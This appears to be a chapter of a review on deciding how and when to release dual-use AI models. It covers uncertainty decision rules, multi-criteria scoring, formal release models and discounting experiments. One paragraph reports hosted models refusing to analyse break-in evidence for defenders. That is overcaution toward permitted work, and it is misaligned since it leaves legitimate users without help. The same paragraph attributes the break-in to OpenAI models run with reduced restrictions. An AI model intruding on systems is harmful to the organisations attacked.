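Sometimes a developer can say only that the probability of the bad state is between 5% and 15%. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) sets out the conditions under which a person's choices fit the following rule. The person calculates each option's expected value under every probability in the range, then chooses the option whose lowest expected value is highest.

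| Plan | Expected value at 5% | Expected value at 15% | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 35 | 25 | 25 |
| Window | 33 | 29 | 29 |
| Restricted | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

The choice is "Window". This rule is less extreme than maximin because its worst case is a 15% chance of the bad state instead of the bad state itself.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* compares this rule with a stricter one, under which a person prefers an option only if it is at least as good under every probability in the range. By this test, "Open now" and "Window" are both better than "Restricted". But "Open now" is better than "Window" at 5% and worse at 15%, so the test doesn't rank them. A person can use it to rule out some options without making a choice that the evidence doesn't support.

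In this example, the lowest result comes from the highest probability in the range, so the rest of the range has no effect. A developer that widened its range to 60% out of caution would switch to "Restricted", because "Window" would then be worth only 11. Evidence that rules out high probabilities is therefore more useful to a developer using this rule than evidence that refines low ones.

### Using a single probability

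Choosing the plan with the highest expected value is the most demanding rule because it requires a probability for each state. At 10%, this rule selects "Window", as the undiscounted totals showed earlier.

If p is the probability of the bad state, "Open now" is worth 40 − 100p, "Window" is worth 35 − 40p, and "Restricted" is worth 12.5. "Open now" is best when p is below about 8.3%, "Restricted" is best when p is above about 56%, and "Window" is best in between.

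The first switching point is close to the assumed 10%, but an error near a switching point loses little. If the developer chooses "Window" and the true probability is 8%, it gives up only 0.2 units on average. But if it chooses "Open now" because it believes the probability is 5%, and the true probability is 20%, it gives up 7 units.

Errors of that size are quite possible. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, a paper from the US research organisation MITRE, Lehner and Yeo (2025) cite a large literature on experts' overconfidence when estimating probabilities. They expect experts judging an AI tool to overrate their own accuracy and underrate how often the AI would correct them. They therefore discourage basing deployment decisions on probabilities that experts supply from judgement.

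The expected value also depends on whose gains and losses the analyst counts. In an invented example, Lehner and Yeo consider a medical facility whose radiologists look for cancer. Counting only the results of the diagnoses, the facility's expected value is 0.18 without AI and 0.40 with it. Once they include the blame that follows when a doctor misses a cancer because of the AI, the value with AI falls to 0.15. This is less than 0.18, so the facility does better to reject the tool even though it helps patients. The laboratory in Commey's model, by contrast, releases too readily because it bears only part of the harm.

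Options with the same average outcome can also differ in ways that people care about. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) discuss two treatments in *Quantifying Harm* for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Four out of five patients survive under either treatment, yet doctors systematically prefer the first. Beckers and colleagues also note that people judge a harm differently when it falls on one identifiable group than when it falls at random. A release that makes millions of people slightly more productive and ruins a few thousand victims of fraud raises the same difficulty, which expected value alone doesn't resolve.

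### Scoring several criteria

Every rule described after dominance requires the developer to start by subtracting harms from benefits. Multi-criteria decision analysis keeps the axes separate for longer. Analysts score each option on each axis, usually from 0 for the worst option to 100 for the best, then give each axis a weight and add up the weighted scores.

The weights should reflect the gap between the worst and best options on each axis, which is why practitioners call them swing weights. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (2024), a British government guide, illustrates this with a family buying a car. The family cares a lot about safety, but if all the cars it is considering are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it won't help the family choose. In a workshop, participants first agree on which axis has the most important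 gap and give that gap a weight of 100. They then rate every other gap against it.

In the worked example, the gap is 35 units for benefit, 7.5 for routine harm and 100 for late loss, which becomes 10 when multiplied by its 10% probability. If participants value every unit equally, they rate these gaps at 100, 21 and 29, which convert to weights of 67% for benefit, 14% for routine harm and 19% for late loss.

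| Plan | Benefit (67%) | Routine harm (14%) | Late loss (19%) | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open now | 100 | 0 | 0 | 67 |
| Window | 71 | 67 | 60 | 69 |
| Restricted | 0 | 100 | 100 | 33 |

The ranking is the same as under expected value because the weights contain the same information. But participants who don't want to state a probability could rate the late-loss gap directly. "Window" stays first for any rating between about 24 and 160, so people with quite different views of the danger could still agree on the plan.

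The result isn't always so stable. In the British guide's example, option A beats option C by 85 to 78.5. When the analysts raise one criterion's weight from 50% to 60% and lower the weights of two others, C wins by 83 to 82.5.

This kind of scoring lets a good result on one axis make up for a bad one on another. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024) suggests setting absolute minimums to remove unacceptable options before scoring. In a release decision, such a minimum is a veto threshold. It protects against a high benefit score outweighing a catastrophic risk, but it also rejects a plan just outside the threshold while passing an almost identical one just inside it.

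### How an extra option can reverse a ranking

Scores that run from the worst option to the best also change when the list of options changes. Suppose the developer adds a plan to publish the weights with almost no safeguards. This "Stripped" plan has the same benefit and routine harm as "Open now" but a late loss of 200, so it is dominated. Adding it extends the late-loss scale from 0–100 to 0–200, which raises the late-loss score of "Open now" from 0 to 50 and that of "Window" from 60 to 80. With the same weights as before, "Open now" has 76 points and "Window" 72, so adding a dominated plan has reversed the order of the other two.

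The reversal happens because the old weights no longer fit the new scale. The late-loss gap has doubled, and if participants rate it again, "Window" returns to first place. The developer can also fix the ends of each scale before listing any options. *PEJWAK* (2026) proves that scores under its method stay the same when options are added or removed, if the scale ends, the weights and the direction of each criterion are fixed in advance. In one of its tests without fixed ends, adding a dominated option reversed three pairwise rankings.

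Adding an option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones. According to *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025), Belton and Gear first showed this rank reversal in the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method that derives scores from comparisons between pairs of options. Saaty and Vargas replied that a new option can legitimately change the context of a decision. That may be true when the new option reveals something about the others, but a plan to strip out safeguards reveals nothing about how well defenders would use a head start. *Multi-Weight Ranking for Multi-Criteria Decision Making* (2023) notes that some type of rank reversal occurs in virtually every multi-criteria decision method.

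### The dispute over cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis converts every effect of an option into one unit, usually money, and compares the totals. When effects are uncertain, analysts normally use expected values, so the calculation at 10% is a simple case of cost-benefit analysis.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* argues that cost-benefit analysis is "poorly suited to safety-critical, high-uncertainty environments". Citing an international standard on risk assessment, it adds that the method handles public goods and unquantifiable harms badly. Both are central to decisions about advanced AI. It lists multi-criteria decision analysis and robust decision making among the alternatives, but considers their suitability for advanced AI largely untested.

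Some safety-critical industries set risk limits that benefits cannot override. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Britain's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

The usual reply is that every rule sets weights, whether or not anyone states them. A developer that chooses "Restricted" by maximin acts as if it believed the bad state had a probability above 56%. A fixed limit gives decisive weight to a risk just above it and none to a risk just below it. Leaving out a harm because analysts can't quantify it gives it a weight of zero. On this view, cost-benefit analysis at least lets critics see the weights. The British government seems to agree, since it allows multi-criteria decision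 analysis only for narrowing a long list of options and requires cost-benefit or cost-effectiveness analysis for the shortlist.

The reply is right that nobody can avoid weights, but it doesn't follow that analysts know what the weights should be. Maximin may imply a probability above 56%, but a developer can use the rule without believing that. Entering 10% in a spreadsheet doesn't make the estimate more reliable, and a single total can hide how weak it is. Cost-benefit analysis is much easier to defend if it includes the switching points, such as the 8.3% and 56% above, so that readers can see which beliefs would change the choice. Lehner and Yeo take a middle position. They regard expected utility, which is expected value measured in terms of what the decision-maker cares about, as the ideal, but they argue that the best practical approximation need not be a model with explicit probabilities.

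### Which rule fits which state of knowledge

Beckers and colleagues match the main rules to what a decision-maker knows. Expected utility fits someone with one set of probabilities, and Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule fits someone with several. Maximin and minimax regret are for people with no probabilities.

A single release can involve several of these states of knowledge. Fraud is common enough that a developer can estimate its yearly rate from the record of earlier models, so expected value is a reasonable rule for it. For attacks on software, the developer may have a record of past attacks but not know how much a new model will change the risk, which suggests using a range of probabilities. A deliberately caused epidemic has almost no relevant record, so minimax regret and tests across many futures suit it better, with a veto threshold if the possible loss is so large that no benefit could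 justify it.

Maximin makes sense if the worst case is ruinous and the safest plan gives up little. It is harder to justify here because "Restricted" gives up more than two thirds of the net benefit of "Open now" in the good state. If a year of restricted access would reveal the true state, "Learn first" has the same worst payoff as "Restricted" (12.5) and is worth 34.5 in the good state, so even a very cautious developer should prefer it.

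When the rules disagree, the switching points show which facts would determine the choice. A developer with good evidence that the probability of the bad state is between 10% and 50% doesn't need a more exact estimate to choose "Window" over the other two original plans.

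## Formal models of AI release

The rules for choosing under uncertainty take payoffs as given. Three formal models published in 2026 derive the payoffs from who has access to an AI system and when. All three concern dual-use AI, which helps attackers as well as defenders, and draw mainly on computer security. Each includes the option of giving defenders access before others, but their results differ on how often this is the best choice.

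### Whom a restriction delays

Commey considers a laboratory choosing among four policies for a finished model. Under controlled access, the laboratory hosts the model or limits it to approved users. Under a defender-first window, it always publishes safeguarded weights at the end. It can also publish the weights immediately, either with safeguards or with almost none. The options do not include keeping the model for internal use only.

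Three groups respond to the choice of release option. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, look for alternatives if they can't get the model directly. They may steal the weights, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a similar foreign release. Defenders look for alternatives too, but a small utility company has fewer ways to get one. Opportunistic attackers have few resources and become a problem mainly when access is easy.

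A restriction delays only people who have no substitute, so it can backfire. If adversaries find a substitute before defenders do, the restriction lengthens the period in which adversaries have the capability and defenders don't.

Commey measures this with a substitution rate, the constant chance per year that a group finds an adequate replacement. The average wait is one divided by the rate. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years on average, while defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years. What an immediate release adds for a group by a given date is

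usefulness of the model to the group × e^(−substitution rate × years)

The second factor is the probability that the group would still have no substitute by then. With the baseline values, release adds 0.43 for adversaries and 0.47 for defenders after one year, so it helps defenders slightly more.

Release can also easily help adversaries more than defenders. If adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both, release adds 0.82 for adversaries and 0.22 for defenders. This is the usual argument for restriction. Even when adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, release can help them more if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence. Opportunistic attackers gain almost the full value of the model from a release, because they would rarely have found a substitute.

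Commey gives one real case in which defenders had worse access to AI models than intruders. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, investigated a break-in to its systems. Commercial hosted models refused to analyse the evidence because their safeguards treated it as attack material, so the company used an open-weight model on its own machines. OpenAI later attributed the break-in to its own models, which it was running with reduced restrictions in an internal test. One case doesn't show how often hosted models refuse defenders' requests, and Hugging Face did not name the providers.

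### The welfare calculation

For each policy, Commey adds up yearly benefits and harms over an unlimited future and then subtracts a one-time loss:

W = ∫ e^(−ρt) × [b − H(t)] dt − I, from t = 0 to infinity

Here b is the yearly benefit, H(t) is the expected harm at time t, ρ is the discount rate, and I is the loss from being unable to recall the model. The integral is the continuous version of the present-value sums in the worked example.

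The harm H(t) has two parts. Opportunistic misuse runs at a steady yearly level under each policy. The other part depends on the capability gap, which is what sophisticated adversaries gain from the model minus what defenders gain, and this harm grows faster as the gap widens. Defenders gain more when more of them take part, because a large and varied group covers more kinds of software. Commey assumes that the defenders chosen for a window have about half the reach of an open release, and that controlled access has less than a fifth.

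With Commey's baseline inputs, the best window lasts 1.72 years. The totals below are from the paper, and the split into components comes from applying its formulas to the same inputs.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm from the gap | Opportunistic misuse | One-time loss | Cost of delay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window of 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −1.067 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 | −1.112 |
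| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | −1.459 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 0 | −1.955 |

The units are arbitrary, so only the order and the comparisons mean anything. All four totals are negative because the harms outweigh the benefits under every policy.

Controlled access almost eliminates opportunistic misuse, but it causes the most harm from the gap because adversaries tend to find a substitute before defenders do. Minimally restricted weights cause less harm from the gap but allow more opportunistic misuse. The window, which gives defenders a head start, ranks first by a small margin, but the head start explains little of its advantage. Harm from the gap is about the same with the window (1.04) as with immediate safeguarded release (1.03). The window does better because it limits opportunistic misuse for a while and postpones the one-time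 loss.

Controlled access ranks third of the paper's four policies because Commey sets its benefit at only 0.08 a year, against 0.34 for safeguarded open weights. That is plausible for a model limited to a few vetted users, but it seems low for guarded general access, where anyone can sign up. If the yearly benefit rose above about 0.22 and nothing else changed, controlled access would rank first. Opening a hosted model to everyone would also increase misuse, so the real effect would be smaller. The paper doesn't include guarded general access as a separate policy, although it is a common option.

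### The point at which release overtakes control

The faster sophisticated adversaries find substitutes, the less controlled access achieves. In a simplified version of the model, where harm rises in proportion to capability, Commey derives the substitution rate at which broad release becomes better than controlled access:

threshold rate = ρ × θ / (1 − θ)

θ is the advantage controlled access would have over release if adversaries could never find a substitute, divided by the total harm they could do if they had the model from the first day. If θ is 0.5, the threshold rate equals the discount rate of 0.35, so release is better if adversaries need less than about 2.9 years on average to find a substitute. If θ is 0.8, the threshold rate is 1.4 and the cutoff falls to about eight and a half months.

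The threshold exists only if θ is between 0 and 1. If opportunistic misuse or the one-time loss is large enough, controlled access is better no matter how quickly adversaries find a substitute. Release is better, even if adversaries never find a substitute, when the benefits of openness are large enough.

The full model has a similar threshold. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, safeguarded open weights do better than controlled access when the average wait is below about three years. The baseline wait is 1.05 years, well below that.

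Nobody has measured how long adversaries actually wait for an adequate substitute. The closest evidence Commey cites comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models. In July 2026 it found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Its 2025 tests had shown a lag of six to ten months. If adversaries found an adequate substitute after five or six months on average, the baseline would favour immediate safeguarded release over any window.

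But an adversary's wait can be shorter or longer than the lag between release dates, because the adversary may steal a model sooner or need more time to put an available one to use. A substitute may also match the original on one task but not another. When Commey adds delays between publication and effective use, broad release becomes less attractive if defenders take longer than sophisticated adversaries to put the same weights to use.

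### When a defender-first window works

Commey also calculates how likely it is that defenders deploy their protection in time, before both the public release and the adversaries' substitute. If defenders finish at rate μ, adversaries find substitutes at rate λ, and the window lasts τ years, the probability of success is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first fraction is the chance that defenders finish before adversaries if the window never closes. The second factor accounts for the closing date.

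In Commey's example of a nearly useless window, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5), adversaries need three months (λ = 4), and the window lasts one year. The probability of success is about 11%. Even a window that never closed would raise it only to 11.1%, so the developer would have to make the defenders faster or the adversaries slower to improve it much.

At the baseline, defenders need 0.4 years (just under five months) on average. A three-month window succeeds 42% of the time, a six-month window 60%, and the chosen 1.72-year window 72%. Most of the protection comes early. After that, the main obstacle is adversaries who have already found a substitute.

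In the worked example, "Window" assumes that a year's head start cuts the late loss from 100 to 40. We can use the formula to check this assumption. If the loss is avoided entirely when defenders finish in time and is unchanged when they don't, "Window" beats "Open now" only if defenders succeed at least half the time. Commey's baseline rates give defenders a 70% chance of success in one year, which is above that threshold. With an 11% chance, "Open now" would be better.

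Success here means that a representative defender has deployed protection. This definition doesn't account for defenders the developer never selected, repairs that don't work, or leaks during the window. Commey therefore recommends using results, such as tested repairs and the number of systems protected, to decide when a window ends.

### How often each policy wins

Because the baseline numbers are illustrative, Commey also tests 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs, including the two substitution rates, the amount of misuse, the effect of safeguards and the one-time losses. Safeguarded open weights have the highest welfare in 43.6% of the combinations, a defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

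Each share is the percentage of tested combinations in which a release option wins. Safeguarded open weights, for example, win in 43.6% of them. A computer program spreads the combinations evenly across ranges that Commey chose, so an unlikely combination counts as much as a likely one. The shares are therefore not the probabilities that each option is the right choice for a particular model.

The result depends heavily on the ranges used. Commey repeats the test with narrower and wider ranges around the same baseline, and the share for controlled access rises from 7.7% in the narrow set to 32.3% in the wide one, with no change in the evidence. The wide set includes cases with much more opportunistic misuse and larger losses from open weights, both of which favour control.

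In an earlier version of the paper, which varied only 11 inputs and held the benefits fixed, controlled access won at 15.9% of the points. Opportunistic misuse and the speed of adversary substitution affected this share most. It rose from 0.8% in the quarter of points with the least opportunistic misuse to 38.4% in the quarter with the most, and fell from 25.7% in the quarter with the slowest substitution to 11.4% in the quarter with the fastest. So although the paper is mainly about substitutes, a developer deciding whether to keep control needs to know at least as much about opportunistic misuse.

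### The discount rate and the date of the late loss

Commey uses a discount rate of 35% a year and keeps it fixed in every test. At that rate, a harm one year away counts for 70% of its size, a harm five years away for 17%, and a harm ten years away for 3%. The economic timing models described earlier use discount rates of 3% or 4%.

A discount rate this high would normally favour options with early benefits and late harms. In this model it favours caution, because Commey counts the one-time loss in full on the day the developer publishes the weights, rather than giving it a separate date. The rate therefore reduces the value of the future benefits but not the loss.

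Suppose an adversary already has an equivalent model and release would bring a steady net gain each year. Commey shows that release is better if

yearly net gain > discount rate × one-time loss

To justify an irreversible release with a one-time loss of 0.38, the yearly gain has to exceed 0.133 at a 35% discount rate but only 0.019 at 5%. Lowering the rate therefore makes release easier to justify, whereas it made this harder in the worked example, where the loss arrived at the end of year 5.

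If the formulas are rerun with a 5% discount rate and the other baseline inputs unchanged, safeguarded open weights come first at −5.50, ahead of controlled access at −9.01 and minimally restricted weights at −10.57. No window of up to two years, the longest Commey allows, beats immediate safeguarded release at that rate. A window does better only when the discount rate is above about 22%.

This happens because a window postpones the one-time loss, and a high discount rate makes a postponed loss count for much less. At the baseline, a delay of 1.72 years reduces the discounted loss from 0.38 to 0.21. That reduction of 0.17 is almost four times the window's lead over immediate release. If the loss fell on the same calendar date regardless of when the developer published, the window would not reduce it and would rank second to immediate release.

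A developer could treat the 0.38 as a later loss that Commey has already discounted back to the release date. The size of the original loss then depends heavily on when it arrives. At a 35% discount rate, a loss ten years after release would have to be about 12.6 units to count as 0.38, and the same loss would count as 7.6 at a 5% rate. With the 5% rate, controlled access ranks first if the loss arrives more than about eight years after release, and some form of release ranks first if it arrives sooner. Anyone using the model for a slow or delayed harm would have to add the date of the harm and choose a suitable discount rate.

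### A laboratory that leads a game

*The Oracle's Gambit*, by Christoph Landolt and three co-authors, examines how long a head start defenders should get. It uses a Stackelberg game, in which one player, here the laboratory, commits to a move and the others respond. The laboratory can release the model to everyone, give defenders a head start of 1 to 48 weeks, or withhold the model from both sides for all 48 weeks. During a head start, the defender uses the new model and the attacker has only the previous one.

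The defender and the attacker then compete week by week over up to three software flaws. Each can attempt one step a week, and better models make each step more likely to succeed. The defender has more steps to complete, and users then take about nine weeks to install a repair, based on industry data. The attacker causes damage every week that it can use a flaw some users haven't repaired. Landolt and his co-authors solve the game backwards, starting with the best moves in the final week.

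The laboratory's payoff is

defender's result − 0.05 × number of weeks the public waits

One unit is the damage one fully exposed flaw does in a week, so 20 weeks of delay count as one unit. The delay term alone represents everything the public loses by waiting.

No one has directly measured how much a model raises the weekly chance of success, so *The Oracle's Gambit* uses estimates from a panel of five copies of GPT-5.1, each playing a different security expert. The panel receives published test results and developers' reports, and estimates five success rates for each of five models, from GPT-4o to Claude Mythos Preview. The procedure adapts the Delphi method, which collects and combines expert estimates.

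The panel's estimates rise with each new model. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, the attacker's weekly chance of succeeding at its main step rises from 0.14 to 0.26, the largest jump in the estimates for the attacking side. The defender's chance of writing a repair rises from 0.24 to 0.31.

When both sides always have the same model, better models barely help the defender. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, the defender's result changes only from −13.79 to −13.22, while attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34. Both sides get faster, but the attacker is ready earlier and users don't install fixes any sooner.

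Under the paper's main settings, with two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview is a 24-week window. This improves the defender's result by 3.48 compared with immediate release and lowers attack frequency from 0.34 to 0.27. The paper likens this policy to Anthropic's restricted release of the model.

To test the result, Landolt and co-authors redraw the success rates 150 times for each change of model, using the spread of the panel's estimates, and solve the game again with one flaw.

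| New model and the one it replaces | Draws in which a window is best | Median window |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o4-mini, replacing GPT-4o | 87% | 25 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, replacing o4-mini | 85% | 19 weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.6, replacing Opus 4.5 | 80% | 11 weeks |
| Claude Mythos Preview, replacing Opus 4.6 | 95% | 12 weeks |

A window is best in 80% to 95% of the draws, but the best length is much less certain. For Mythos Preview, it rises from 12 to 24 weeks when the number of flaws goes from one to two, and real software has far more than two.

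The percentages reflect only disagreement within the panel. All five experts are the same language model with different instructions, so they probably share errors that their disagreement doesn't show. The cost of delay is 0.05 in every draw. *The Oracle's Gambit* takes that value from the range where an intermediate window is best in a synthetic test. For Mythos Preview, an intermediate window remains best across the range of costs examined, though its length changes.

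### The limits of a zero-sum game

*The Oracle's Gambit* treats the contest as zero-sum, so every unit of damage to the defender is an equal gain to the attacker. This guarantees that the game has a single value, which makes the policies easy to compare. It also means the attacker in the model tries only to maximize damage. Real attackers have costs and may prefer a small, safe profit to greater damage, so the paper presents its harm figures as an upper bound.

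The choice between policies depends on the difference in harm between them, and an upper bound on harm under each policy isn't necessarily an upper bound on that difference. A window might do more good than the game implies if faster repairs led some attackers to give up because attacking was no longer worthwhile. It would do less good if most attackers would never have tried to exploit the flaws.

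A zero-sum game also leaves out outcomes that both sides prefer and losses to one side that the other doesn't gain. When an attack shuts down a hospital's computers for a week, the harm to patients can far exceed what the attacker earns. The game can't represent a new model's value to people uninvolved in security, so the paper adds a separate loss from delay.

The defender can also see exactly how far the attacker has got. Landolt et al. accept that this overstates the defender's strength, but argue that it doesn't affect the choice of policy, because the window protects by giving the defender a better model.

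### Choosing the window and liability together

In the other two models, defenders work as hard as they can, but a real company may not, especially if its customers bear most of the losses from a break-in. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker who both search for unknown weaknesses in the bank's software. The bank repairs the weaknesses it finds, but the attacker needs only one to break in. A policymaker chooses how long the bank has early access to the AI and what share of the harm from a breach the bank must pay for (its liability).

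The window gives the bank time to repair its weaknesses, and liability determines how much effort it puts into repairs. Gans finds that partial liability can be better than full liability. An attacker who expects quick repairs hurries, and the bank's extra spending under full liability can then exceed the harm it prevents.

In an invented example, a breach costs society 100 and the window is short. With half liability, the bank spends 5 on defence and has a 20% chance of a breach, for an expected total cost of 25. With full liability, it spends 12, but the attacker hurries, so the chance falls only to 15% and the expected total cost is higher, at 27.

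With a long window, the attacker has no access while the bank prepares, so hurrying doesn't help. Half liability now costs 19 (5 in spending plus 14 for a 14% chance of a breach), and full liability costs 17 (12 in spending plus 5 for a 5% chance). This agrees with Gans's result that the best level of liability never falls as the window gets longer, and that full liability is best when the window is long enough.

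The public also loses benefits while access is limited. Suppose this loss is 1 for the short window, 4 for the long one and 30 for withholding the model entirely, and the security loss from immediate release is 33. The table shows the sum of the two losses for different values of public access.

| Value of public access | Immediate release | Short window | Long window | Withholding | Cheapest option |
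|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as high | 33 | 25.5 | 19 | 15 | Withholding |
| As described | 33 | 26 | 21 | 30 | Long window, full liability |
| Three times as high | 33 | 28 | 29 | 90 | Short window, half liability |
| Ten times as high | 33 | 35 | 57 | 300 | Immediate release |

In the example, withholding is best when the public loses little by going without the model, immediate release is best when the public loses a lot, and staged access is best in between. Gans likewise finds that any of the three can be best, and that a higher value of availability can justify both a shorter window and weaker liability. A policymaker who shortens a window while keeping full liability may therefore push the bank into spending more on protection than it is worth.

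Gans also shows that when AI makes both sides better at finding weaknesses, staged access becomes the best choice in more circumstances. The window doesn't have to get longer, probably because the bank also finishes its search sooner. These results apply when the bank starts with few weaknesses, so they may not hold for organisations with old and poorly maintained systems.

### Why the three models disagree

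| Assumption | Commey | *The Oracle's Gambit* | Gans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits of wider access | A separate yearly benefit for each policy | A cost of 0.05 for each week the public waits | A value of availability, which delay reduces |
| Substitutes during a restriction | Adversaries and defenders find them at different rates | None; the attacker keeps the previous model | The window excludes the attacker |
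| Late harm | A one-time loss on the day of release | None after 48 weeks | Harm comes from a breach at the bank |
| Best policy | Depends on misuse, substitutes and benefits | Usually a window | Withholding, staged access or immediate release |

Much of the disagreement comes from how the models treat substitutes, meaning equivalent models that attackers can get elsewhere. *The Oracle's Gambit* assumes that attackers have no substitute until the window ends. If a rival published an equivalent model 12 weeks into a 24-week window, the last 12 weeks would have the same drawbacks but give no protection. Commey proves that the best window shrinks towards zero as adversaries find substitutes faster. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, bigger improvements in AI lengthen the best window because they widen the defender's temporary lead. But if rivals improve just as quickly, the lead may not last long enough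 for the defender to use it.

The two models would still disagree if sophisticated adversaries in Commey's baseline could never find a substitute. Controlled access would then rank first at about −0.50, ahead of the longest permitted window at −0.80. The remaining disagreement comes from what withholding means in each model. Commey's defenders can still find substitutes under controlled access, and a few benefit from the model directly. In *The Oracle's Gambit*, withholding leaves the defender with the old model for all 48 weeks, which helps explain why a window does better there.

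In both Commey and Gans, a large benefit from early public access can change the release choice. A high cost of delay has the same effect in the game, but at the standard value, the cost of a 24-week wait is only 1.2 units, about a third of the defender's gain.

The models also differ in whose interests they use to rank policies. Commey ranks them by their value to society and warns that a laboratory may choose differently. A company that sells hosted access may restrict a model to protect its revenue, while a company that wants its model to become the industry standard may open it too soon. The laboratory in *The Oracle's Gambit* weighs the defender's losses in full against its own cost of delay. A real company has little reason to count those losses in full unless the law or its customers make it do so.

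For a developer who worries about irreversible losses, the first two models are weakest in how they treat late harm. The game ends after 48 weeks, so an epidemic that began in the second year would not affect the result. Commey includes lasting losses but not when they occur. In both models, the laboratory also commits to a plan at the start, knowing all the success rates, so neither can value a plan like "Learn first".

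Commey lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including the time adversaries and defenders need to find substitutes, the time from access to deployed protection, and the number of attackers that only an easy public release would enable. Developers could start by recording these in release reviews. For each model, they would need the dates of the announcement, hosted access and publication of the weights, and the date each group of users started using the model. With records for a dozen releases, analysts could replace the assumed substitution rates with estimates and see whether past windows gave defenders a real head start.

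## Experiments and surveys on delay, harm and benefit

The formal models use weights for delay, harm and benefit that the modellers chose themselves. Psychologists and economists have measured how people weigh these factors, mostly through hypothetical choices about modest sums of money. People usually discount future benefits much more than future harms. They respond weakly to the size of either, and they tend to think that useful things are also safe. Little of this research concerns AI.

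### Delay shrinks gains more than losses

The economist Richard Thaler ran one of the early experiments on delay in 1981. According to *Time Discounting* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002), his respondents were on average indifferent between $15 at once and $60 in a year, between $250 and $350, and between $3,000 and $4,000. With continuous compounding, these answers imply yearly discount rates of 139%, 34% and 29%, so people were more patient about larger amounts. Thaler also found that people discounted losses, such as fines, far less than gains.

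Hardisty and Weber (2009), in *Discounting Future Green*, tested whether this difference holds outside money. In the first of three online studies, 65 people imagined winning a $250 lottery prize and chose repeatedly between taking it now and taking a different amount in a year. They made similar choices about a parking fine, cleaner or dirtier air, better public transport and uncollected garbage. From the point where each person switched, Hardisty and Weber calculated a discount parameter k:

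present value = future amount / (1 + k × years of delay)

The average k for money gains was 0.35, which means a gain one year away had to be 35% larger to match a gain today. At that rate, $250 now was worth about as much as $337.50 in a year. For money losses k was only 0.06, so losing $250 now was as bad as losing $265 in a year.

The second study added health outcomes and recruited its 118 participants from the ten US postal areas with the worst air, so that the pollution questions would be relevant to them. The table shows what outcome in a year participants considered equal to an immediate one.

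| Immediate outcome | Equivalent gain in a year | Equivalent loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| $250 | $395 | $267.50 |
| 40-point change in the air quality index | 58 points | 45.2 points |
| 12 weeks of better or worse health | 21.2 weeks | 11.9 weeks |

People discounted health gains the most and health losses not at all. On average they would have accepted a slightly longer illness to have it now. Whether an outcome was a gain or a loss mattered more than whether it concerned money, air or health. Calculated from the paper's means and standard deviations, the gap between gains and losses was about 0.5 to 1.1 standard deviations in the first study and 0.7 to 1.1 in the second. The differences between health and the other two domains were 0.2 to 0.5. The paper prints larger effect sizes for gains against losses, including one of 4.6, but they don't match its means and standard deviations.

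The third study, with 146 people, extended the delay to ten years. Participants judged 28 days of dirtier air starting now to be as bad as 34 days starting in a year or 58 days starting in ten years. These answers imply a discount rate of about 21% for a one-year delay, but under 8% a year for a ten-year delay. Some governments also use discount rates that decline over time, though the participants weren't reasoning like economists. When they listed their thoughts, a fifth mentioned interest or investment in the money scenarios, and nobody did for air quality.

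### How well the finding has held up

In the largest later test, *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022) collected usable answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries. They looked for people who would, for example, rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year but also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. About 40% of participants showed this asymmetry, which was the most common of the five anomalies tested, both overall and in 49 of the countries. Gong, Krantz and Weber, in *Why Chinese Discount Future Financial and Environmental Gains but not Losses*, also found that their Chinese and American participants discounted gains more than losses.

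In *Individual Discount Rates*, Matousek, Havranek and Irsova combined experimental estimates and found that people were more patient when the question was framed negatively. After correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results, they found an average discount rate of 33% a year.

The average effect is therefore well supported, but people differ a lot. In Ruggeri and colleagues' short test, most participants did not show the asymmetry. In Hardisty and Weber's second study, 43% of people did not discount health losses or preferred to have them sooner, compared with 7% for health gains. How steeply someone discounted gains was also a poor predictor of how they discounted losses.

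The usual explanation for this asymmetry is emotional. In *The sign effect in temporal discounting does not require the hippocampus*, Patt, Strang and Verfaellie (2024) attribute it to the stronger feelings people expect from losses. Waiting for something unpleasant is itself unpleasant, so some people want it over with. *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* reports six studies with 1,077 participants that support this explanation. The asymmetry was stronger for future events than for past ones, and the difference followed the emotions people felt while anticipating or remembering an event. The studies ruled out several rival explanations, including uncertainty and loss aversion (the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain).

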